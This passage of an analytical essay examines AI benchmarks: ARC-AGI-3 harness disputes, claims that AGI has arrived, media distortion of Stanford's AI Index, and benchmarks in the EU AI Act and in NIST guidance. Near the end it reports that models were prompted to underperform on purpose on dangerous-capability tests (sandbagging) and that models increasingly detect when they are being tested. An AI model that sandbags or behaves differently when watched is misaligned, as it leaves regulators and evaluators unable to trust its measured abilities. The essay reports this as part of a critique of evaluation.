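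Commercial models improved faster, often with the help of extra software. The company Poetiq built a program that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its solutions, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from 81 cents to $31. By late December Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with an OpenAI model. A year earlier Chollet had seen rising scores as a sign of a new ability, but now the technology news site The Decoder ran the headline *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

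Some evidence supported the less flattering reading. ARC puzzles store colors as digits. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the color code, but the model's reasoning included phrases like "Green (3)", with the right color for the digit. It had evidently learned the code in training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go further by repeatedly having a model invent and solve similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically, and training the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, few of the secret ones would be unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to both versions, "either incidentally or intentionally".

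The color code proves that the model had been exposed to ARC data, which has been public since 2019, but not that anyone generated millions of puzzles. Either way, Chollet's formula counts the training as experience, while the benchmark score doesn't account for it. A model that scores 90% may therefore be less intelligent, by his 2019 definition, than one that scores 60%.

### Games without instructions

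ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To keep the games different from one another, the designers checked whether a single short program could solve two of them.

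The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. This measure is much closer to the 2019 definition than a percentage of solved puzzles, because it counts wasted moves, which are a form of experience. It still does not account for anything a model learned before the game began.

At launch, people could solve 100% of the games and leading AI systems scored below 1%. These figures measure different things, because the 100% means that people were able to solve every game, not that a typical person solved them all with perfect efficiency. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI later estimated from the logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

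Even compared with 48%, a score below 1% was very low. ARC Prize analyzed 160 runs by two leading models and found recurring mistakes, which The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. On 9 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a record with 7.8%. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay published that month in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called the score very high compared with other models but very low compared with people. It also asked whether such results would matter little once models had better memories.

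### The harness dispute

Memory did affect the scores. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026), OpenAI attributed much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

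OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning between moves and the other to summarize old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. If OpenAI's figure of 48% for the average tester is right, the two changes closed about 70% of the model's gap to that tester.

OpenAI had an interest in this result, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just taken the record with 30.2%. OpenAI's 38.3% did not show that Sol was better, because it came from the public games, while Anthropic's score came from a different set, on which Sol had scored lower to begin with. But Chollet largely accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objected only to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it. He accepted general settings available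 to every customer, as long as the settings and costs were reported, even though different settings for different companies might make comparisons less equal.

ARC Prize then began to report two results, one with its standard harness and one with a provider adapter. The standard harness is the same for every model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter uses the company's own features for keeping reasoning and summarizing long conversations. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

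With the adapter, Astra's reasoning setting hardly affected its score, which was 96.7% even at "none". With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. At the highest reasoning setting with the adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The shorthand it invented in its notes for each game's rules and plans may explain how it did this. For example, "extend8 to3" meant lengthening the color-8 mechanism to 3. ARC Prize reported that it had been wrong to expect that even winning models would need much more exploration than people.

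The most widely shared comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these scores came from different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, still an enormous improvement in two months. Constantin's title is wrong to credit the harness alone. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with much the same two harness features, so Astra's 99.9% depended on both the model and the harness.

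### Scores at the end of 2026

By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed six releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 96% on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. When the benchmark launched eight months earlier, no leading system had reached 1%.

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard-harness scores that are much lower than those headline figures:

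| Model | Standard harness | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard harness but third of these four in the other column. Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that rankings hold up even when scores don't, but here the rankings don't hold up for the models people most want to compare.

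The competition was for systems that run offline. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen's system, entered as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the secret puzzles, up from the previous year's 24.03%. Three other teams also passed 85%, ARC Prize's threshold for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's result the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. On ARC-AGI-3, the best offline entry, from Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%, and the test's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

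Chen's system was built for grid puzzles, and none of the reports present it as an AGI. It still scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model that scored 90.4% in July, though the two took different sets of puzzles.

The versions of ARC-AGI also don't clearly measure the same thing. In November, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and 7.8%. Part of that difference came from the harness, but someone who knew only that a model had done well on "ARC-AGI" could have badly misjudged how it would do on the next version. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

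### "AGI has arrived"

In September 2026, after Astra's release, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He thought people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman's statement nor Huang's came with a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman offered a personal judgement and Huang a bare assertion. Constantin wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score", but the AGI Society's account treats the score and the claims separately. Neither man gave the score as the basis for his claim, although it may have influenced both.

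The score showed a narrower but still impressive ability. With its reasoning preserved between moves, Astra could work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games, usually in fewer moves than the median person who finished them. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize stressed that they lack the complexity of the real world. The foundation called the result a "major milestone" but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

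The AGI Society assessed Astra against proposed tests of general intelligence, from Turing's imitation game to recent benchmarks, but the evidence was incomplete. For the imitation game, it came from earlier GPT models, and for some other abilities nobody had tested Astra directly. The available results were uneven, with Astra scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, appeared within days of the AGI statements, but a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalize and verify it.

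Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up earlier with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Because they had chosen the tasks and the threshold in advance, both sides could check the claim against something other than their impressions of the latest model. The threshold is still as arbitrary as any other, and someone else would choose other tasks.

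### Does failure rule out AGI?

ARC Prize says that saturating ARC-AGI-3 is not "proof of achieving AGI", but that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with the standard harness. In effect, it treats passing as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Yue and colleagues took much the same position on MMMU, and it is a sensible way to make such a claim. How well the test works depends on how often AGIs and other systems would pass.

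How strongly a pass suggests that a system is an AGI depends partly on how many other systems would pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems (10%) are AGIs, and 95 of those 100 would pass the test. If half of the 900 other systems would also pass, only 95 of the 545 passing systems, or 17%, are AGIs. If just 5% of the others would pass, 95 of the 140 passing systems, or 68%, are AGIs.

| Share of AGIs that would pass | Share of other systems that would pass | Chance of AGI after a pass | Chance of AGI after a failure |
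|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |

A pass on ARC-AGI-2 seems to be weak evidence of general intelligence by itself. Four teams passed the 85% mark with offline systems in 2026, and other specialized programs had already solved some ARC puzzles. A network with only 7 million parameters scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

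For ARC-AGI-3 the number is harder to guess. No offline entry has won the grand prize, so the games are evidently harder for specialized systems. But judging a model like Astra requires the pass rate among general-purpose models that are *not* AGIs, and people can't calculate that without first agreeing on which models are AGIs. Someone who thinks that none of the six releases above 96% is an AGI has to accept that advanced non-AGI models often pass, which makes a pass poor evidence and the 17% a better estimate than the 68%. Someone who thinks all six are AGIs needs a reason other than the fact that they passed.

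The other half of the rule, that a system that fails is not an AGI, looks safer, because failure lowers the chance of AGI from 10% to about 1% in the top two rows of the table. Strictly, failure would rule AGI out only if every AGI passed. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the test gives an AGI a fair chance. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games. If a pass means matching the human baseline overall, Astra failed with the first harness and effectively passed with the second, so the rule would exclude it as an AGI only on the first result.

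The adapter seems fairer than the standard harness for comparing models with people, because it lets a model remember its reasoning between moves, as the people who set the baseline could. Under the standard harness, a model forgets its reasoning after every move and starts again from a few lines of text. ARC Prize reasonably argues that a system as adaptable as a person should notice this and write itself better notes, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that models can do quite well this way. The standard harness is also a good choice for comparing models with one another, because it gives them identical conditions.

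If the standard harness would cause 40% of AGIs to fail, a failure lowers the chance of AGI only from 10% to 4.5%, as in the last row. The failure is still evidence against AGI, but it no longer rules it out. The low scores of early 2026 need the same correction. They showed that certain models did badly in a particular harness, and some of what looked like weak reasoning was forgetting. A failure is much stronger evidence when it persists across every reasonable harness, including the one the developer recommends.

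### ARC-AGI-3 and paid freelance work

Chollet originally required a measured relation between the benchmark and real-world tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* argues, in a passage on "predictive power", that the earlier puzzles signalled the arrival of reasoning models and of the coding agents that followed. The timing fits, but this is an after-the-fact account of one technological change, and many other scores rose in the same period. Establishing a statistical relation would need many models, each with a benchmark score and a record of how well it did real work.

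One source of such records is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects that clients had paid for is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. A table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) lists scores of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

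Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score is 99.9% and Claude Fable 5.2's is 97.7%, but Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard. Scores on the standard harness do match the order of the freelance results, with 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.7% for Astra. With only two models, though, a test unrelated to freelance work would get the order right half the time.

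The low freelance scores don't settle whether AI systems have reached AGI either. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns compared with people. The freelance projects are judged against professional work in each field, so most people would also fail most of them, though an ordinary person given months to learn animation or architecture might do much better. Neither ARC-AGI-3, whose games take minutes, nor the Remote Labor Index, which evaluates finished projects, tests whether an AI could learn a trade in the same way.

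## What the public and policymakers are told

Few people outside AI research read benchmark papers. Most learn about a result from a chart, a news story or a government report, each of which shortens the account it draws on. A well-known case from April 2024 shows how much this can leave out.

### From nine benchmarks to one headline

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, part of a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, charts AI performance since 2012 on nine benchmarks, including ImageNet, SQuAD, SuperGLUE, MMLU and MATH, a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems. The index team chose each benchmark to represent one task, and the chart's legend gives the task first and the benchmark in brackets. SQuAD 1.1 appears as "Basic-level reading comprehension" and SQuAD 2.0 as "Medium-level reading comprehension", although the main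 difference is that the second version adds questions the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer.

To fit all nine benchmarks on one chart, the team divided each year's best score by the human baseline. In 2023 the best system solved 84.3% of the MATH problems and the human baseline was 90%, so MATH appears at about 94%. A line at 100% is labeled "Human baseline", which makes nine groups of people look like one. SuperGLUE's human scores came mostly from crowdworkers, MMLU's expert figure was partly an educated guess, and the chapter doesn't describe the people who scored 90% on MATH.

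Whether a model appears to outperform humans can depend on which humans are used as the baseline. In the same chapter, a chart of GPQA results shows 72.5% for experts, 30.5% for non-experts and 41% for GPT-4 with a search tool. By the main chart's method, GPT-4 would score 57% of the human baseline if the baseline were experts, and 134% if it were non-experts. The text beside the GPQA chart gives different figures from the chart, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, without explanation.

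Stanford HAI's written summary was fairly careful. Its first heading is "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all", and the text below it notes that AI still trailed people in competition mathematics, visual commonsense reasoning and planning. A few pages later, though, Stanford HAI wrote that AI performance had surpassed "human capabilities across a range of tasks". It also took low scores on MMMU as "evidence of MMMU's effectiveness as a benchmark for assessing AI reasoning capabilities". Low scores show that a test is hard, but not that it measures reasoning, since models would also do badly if the pictures were too blurred to read.

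The journal *Nature* covered the index under the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". Mitchell (2024), in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, quotes the headline and the article's main claim. The table traces the reading result from the original paper to the headline.

| Step | Description | What this step dropped |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD paper | Systems and crowdworkers mark the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question | |
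| Stanford HAI's chart | "Basic-level reading comprehension (SQuAD 1.1)", as a percentage of the human baseline | The format of the task and who the people were |
| Main claim in *Nature* | Systems such as ChatGPT "very nearly match or exceed human performance" in tasks including reading comprehension | "Basic-level", the name of the benchmark, and which system got which score |
| *Nature*'s headline | "AI now beats humans at basic tasks" | "Very nearly" and the names of the tasks |

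*Nature* also reprinted the chart, so a careful reader could find the names of the benchmarks. But the article's main claim gave ChatGPT as an example of the systems responsible, which was not in the chart. The chart shows the best score on each benchmark in each year, whichever system achieved it. By Stanford HAI's dates, AI passed the human baseline for classifying images in 2015, for basic reading in 2017, for reasoning about pictures in 2020 and for drawing inferences from text in 2021, all before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The "now" in the headline was years late for these tasks, and no single system had passed the human baseline on all of them.

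Other summaries of the index varied. The United Nations University (UNU) wrote that AI had surpassed people on "several benchmarks", and in the next sentence credited it with "superhuman performance" in image classification, visual reasoning and English language understanding. The American business programme Marketplace used a short but milder headline: *AI is surpassing humans in several areas, Stanford report says* (2024). Directly below it was a warning from the index's editor-in-chief that AI still "trails behind humans" in some areas.

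Even a benchmark with a modest name can be described in grand terms. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global issues, calls MNIST's handwritten digits "pivotal in assessing the basic perceptual and pattern recognition capabilities" of AI.

### Mitchell's reply

Mitchell, who had criticized the names of benchmarks in 2021, replied to *Nature* two weeks later. Her main point was that a system can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without beating them at the ability itself. She gave four reasons why a score can mislead:

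- The questions and answers may have been in the system's training data.
- The system may have trained on very similar questions and be reusing familiar patterns.
- It may be using a shortcut. One system that recognized skin cancer in photographs relied partly on rulers, which appeared less often beside harmless growths.
- The score may not predict real-world performance as it would for a person.

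Mitchell gives four reasons for doubt but doesn't show which of them affected which of the nine benchmarks. Secret training data, for example, is a bigger worry with GPT-4 than with the image classifiers of 2015. But her main point doesn't depend on any of the four, because even without leaks or shortcuts, a SQuAD score would measure only how well a system marks words in paragraphs.

*Nature*'s headline also called for new benchmarks. Mitchell agreed but thought better methods mattered more. She wanted researchers to vary the wording of the questions and the concepts behind them, control for shortcuts, and study how systems arrive at their answers.

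The news story conveyed so little that a commenter on her post, who evidently knew the field, guessed that the mathematics claim referred to AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with a theorem prover. The result actually came from a model based on GPT-4, on a different kind of test.

### Do the names change what people believe?

Headlines show what journalists wrote, but readers may have believed more or less than that. As evidence about the public, Sühr and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the metaphors people use for AI, which by their summary have become more human-like. That shift could have many causes. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots, which would encourage human-like metaphors whatever benchmarks were called.

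An experiment could isolate the effect of a benchmark's name on people's trust in an AI system. Researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that a system "solved 84% of a set of competition mathematics problems" and the other half that it "scored 84% in mathematical reasoning". They would then ask both groups whether they would trust the system to check a mortgage calculation. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference in trust would have to come from the wording. If the broader name raised the share who trusted the system from 50% to 60%, a study with about 385 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

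The researchers would also need to test the system on mortgage calculations. If it does them almost perfectly, the group that trusts it more has the more accurate belief, even if a misleading name led them to it. A null result would suggest that critics should worry less about names and more about leaked questions or poor baselines.

### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a formal role. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) list where the Act relies on them. All seven researchers work at the European Commission's research centre, though they write in a personal capacity.

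Under the EU AI Act, benchmarks are expected to help developers of high-risk systems meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Here a score is treated as a result on a specific task, so a regulator can ask, for instance, how often a system sorts job applications correctly. The act also uses benchmarks to help decide which "general-purpose" models pose a systemic risk, which requires regulators to assess a model's "high-impact capabilities". No single task corresponds to those capabilities, so a score has to be used as evidence of something broader, and someone has to justify that inference.

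The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The term describes a model's range of uses, as it does for a computer, and does not imply that a single mental ability underlies them. A regulator can therefore classify a model as general-purpose without deciding whether it is intelligent.

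Eriksson and colleagues also reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups:

- poor collection and documentation of data
- weak construct validity
- neglect of the social setting in which people use AI
- a narrow range of tests, mostly of English text
- commercial pressure
- gaming of the scores
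- benchmarks that become standard mainly because others cite them
- saturation
- risks that nobody has thought to test for

Several of the examples would worry a regulator. One model seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately, but it was detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% after researchers removed the images with drains. GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a contest website had published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later, probably because it had memorized the earlier answers. Few developers give outsiders the means to detect such problems. In one study, only nine of 30 models came with any report on the overlap between training and test data. In another, only four of 24 leading language benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results.

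A comparison of medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are "currently ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of giving policymakers the assurances they want. They add that citation counts are a poor guide to which benchmarks to trust, and that regulators need a standard way to judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy. They don't think everyone has to use the same benchmarks.

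The review can't show how common these faults are, because it covers papers mainly about what is wrong with benchmarks. But the conclusion requires only that serious faults occur in well-known benchmarks and that outsiders often can't detect them. The larger survey by Bean's team also supports it, since almost half of the 445 benchmark papers surveyed offered no evidence or argument for validity. Eriksson and colleagues still have some hope for testing, and compare AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which regulators already hold to strict safety standards.

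### The International AI Safety Report and NIST's guidance

The International AI Safety Report summarizes the evidence for governments. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. Bengio and colleagues mostly treat scores as results on specific tasks. They write that leading systems reached gold-medal level "on International Mathematical Olympiad questions", which claims no more than the result supports. They also report that the same systems had trouble counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

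They call this uneven pattern "jagged". Unlike a single score, that description gives policymakers a reason to ask about the particular task they care about. The press release kept some of this caution. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) said that AI had exceeded the performance of PhD-level experts "on science benchmarks", a qualifier of the kind that *Nature*'s headline left out. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes a more direct warning about an "evaluation gap", which means that benchmark results "alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

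In January 2026, the US agency NIST published draft guidance on benchmark tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for the technical staff who run the tests. The first of its three sections covers defining an evaluation's purpose and choosing benchmarks to suit it. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective, but considers them useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money.

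NIST's statisticians also tie scores to the tasks tested, by distinguishing benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, was for 22 language models. Their estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty levels that the question writers had assigned, which ranged from hard undergraduate to expert. A policymaker who hears that a model answers "expert-level" questions may assume that it finds undergraduate questions easy, and that could be wrong.

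The other reason concerns reliability. The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about spotting invalid logic. But they were more consistent on the table questions when they attempted the same question again. Consistent failures are easier to manage, because an office can learn which questions to keep away from the system. If the errors come and go at random, someone has to check every answer. Researchers at Princeton University also raised reliability with NIST, submitting their findings on AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

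NIST is even more cautious about its own test programme, AITE. It warns in its FAQ that results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks", because the programme has few datasets so far. It adds that it does not endorse any product. A company would find it hard to present an AITE result as a measure of general intelligence without contradicting NIST.

In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, published a best-practice document that treats the interpretation of results as out of scope. That is a reasonable limit for a technical manual. But the mistake in *Nature*'s headline was an error of interpretation, and officials who get no help with interpreting scores will depend on whoever summarizes them.

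### The ARC Prize Foundation's advice to the White House

The organization behind ARC-AGI made larger claims to policymakers in March 2025, when it answered a White House request for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. In *ARC Prize Foundation Response*, Wagner (2025) described ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark of how efficiently AI models acquire new skills, an ability she called "the essence of intelligence". She also wrote that benchmarks generate "ground truth" about what systems can do, and that this shapes decisions on research, security and government procurement.

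ARC-AGI-1 scores accurately measured the percentage of puzzles solved. Describing them as a measure of general ability assumes that the benchmark is valid for that purpose, but in 2019 Chollet had listed its unestablished validity among its weaknesses. An agency choosing software to process benefit claims would have learned very little from the scores.

Wagner described other people's benchmarks more precisely than the foundation's own test, ARC-AGI. She fairly described MMLU as a test of "knowledge-recall" and FrontierMath as one of "domain specific tasks", but used "generalization" for ARC-AGI. Her practical advice was also better than her description of ARC-AGI. She recommended a government centre that would keep a varied portfolio of benchmarks and report regularly to Congress and federal agencies, so no single score would decide policy.

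The ARC Prize Foundation had an interest in recommending a varied portfolio of benchmarks, since it asked the government to work with independent benchmarking organizations like itself. But most critics of benchmarks would want a varied portfolio too. The foundation's public summary, *Benchmarks Matter*, says that evaluations also shape trade policy.

After the White House published the plan in July, the ARC Prize Foundation (2025) announced that all three of its recommendations had "made it into the final plan". The plan did give several agencies, including NIST, the job of developing evaluations. This shows that the foundation and the government agreed, but not that one persuaded the other, because other organizations could have recommended the same things. In the same statement, the foundation described learning efficiency, the ability that ARC-AGI-3 was designed to measure, as "a proxy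 for general, human-like intelligence", replacing the earlier word "essence". "Proxy" is better because it distinguishes learning efficiency from intelligence, but the foundation gave no measurements of how closely the two are related.

### Lawyers, chatbots and exam results

Sühr and colleagues warn of "false certification", in which people assume an AI system is qualified because it passed an exam that would qualify a person. Their example is a Wyoming case in which a federal judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had invented. They write that the case demonstrates the risk of attributing human-like abilities to AI based solely on human tests.

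The lawyers put invented cases before a court, which is good evidence that they trusted the system too much but poor evidence that exam results were the cause. Sühr and colleagues don't show that the three had heard of GPT-4's bar exam score, let alone that it influenced them. The lawyers might have trusted the system because it wrote fluently and its citations looked real, or they might have been in a hurry. Better evidence of a link to the exam would be testimony from the lawyers, or a survey showing that lawyers who know about the score check citations less often.

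Even so, the danger they describe is plausible. A bar exam helps qualify people as lawyers because those who pass it usually have other abilities it doesn't test. They can look up a precedent, and they know that inventing one could end their career. A model can pass without that ability or knowledge. Eriksson and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day". The exam doesn't require candidates to find real precedents, so a correct reading of GPT-4's score would have given the lawyers no reason to trust its citations.

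Sühr and colleagues are also concerned about liability. They describe a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old, in which the company Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech under the First Amendment. They suggest that companies may find it easier to shift blame to AI systems if people believe the systems have personalities and intelligence.

The lawsuit doesn't show that inflated descriptions blur liability. A free-speech defence doesn't require the system to be intelligent, since a publisher could make one for a novel, and Sühr and colleagues don't connect the defence with any test score. A clearer example would be a company that told a court its system had made an independent decision and cited the system's results on human tests as support. Until someone finds such a case, blurred liability is a possible consequence of inflated descriptions, but there is less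 evidence for it than for overtrust.

### Low scores as reassurance

A grand benchmark name can make low scores misleading as well as high ones, though critics mostly worry about the high ones. If a test has "AGI" in its name and the best systems score close to zero, an official might conclude that powerful AI is far away and that rules can wait. The ARC Prize Foundation's website has carried the banner "AGI remains unsolved. New ideas still needed." The foundation probably meant to encourage researchers, but a busy official could find the banner reassuring.

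One problem with taking comfort in low scores is that they can rise very quickly. On MATH, the best result went from 6.9% in 2021 to 84.3% in 2023. On ARC-AGI-3, leading systems went from below 1% to above 96% in eight months. Every leading model did badly on Humanity's Last Exam when it came out in January 2025, but a year later the best score was 38.3%, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). The article compares this kind of progress to cramming for an exam. If that is right, the later scores overstate how much the models' abilities improved, but the early scores still didn't show that progress would be slow.

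A low score on a general test also reveals little about specific dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Leading systems still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, so a government that waited for a high score on an "AGI" test before considering the risk of biological weapons would have acted too late.

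Some low scores also understate what a model can do. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could try this too, a practice researchers call sandbagging. Models may also behave differently during tests without being told to. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

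It is unclear how many officials have become less concerned about AI because of a low score. But the mistake would be easy to make, because it rests on the same assumption as *Nature*'s headline, that a benchmark measures the whole ability it is named after.

### A more accurate headline

*Nature*'s headline covered nine benchmarks with different systems and different groups of people, so no single headline could describe them all accurately. A journalist would have to choose one. The mathematics result would need more research, because Stanford HAI's chapter describes the system only as "GPT-4-based" and doesn't identify the people who set the baseline. Enough is known about the reading result to write this:

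> **AI trained for the task picks out answers in Wikipedia paragraphs more exactly than crowdworkers**
>
> Systems given the right paragraph beat paid online workers on the SQuAD test, which suggests the systems can find answers in similar passages.

The task is marking answers, and the comparison group is crowdworkers. The test setup is simple. The system sees one paragraph and one question and can only mark words. This is worth mentioning because finding the right paragraph is often the harder part. "More exactly" refers to the exact-match score, on which machines first passed people. The last clause limits the inference to similar passages. I removed "now" because the result was more than six years old by 2024.
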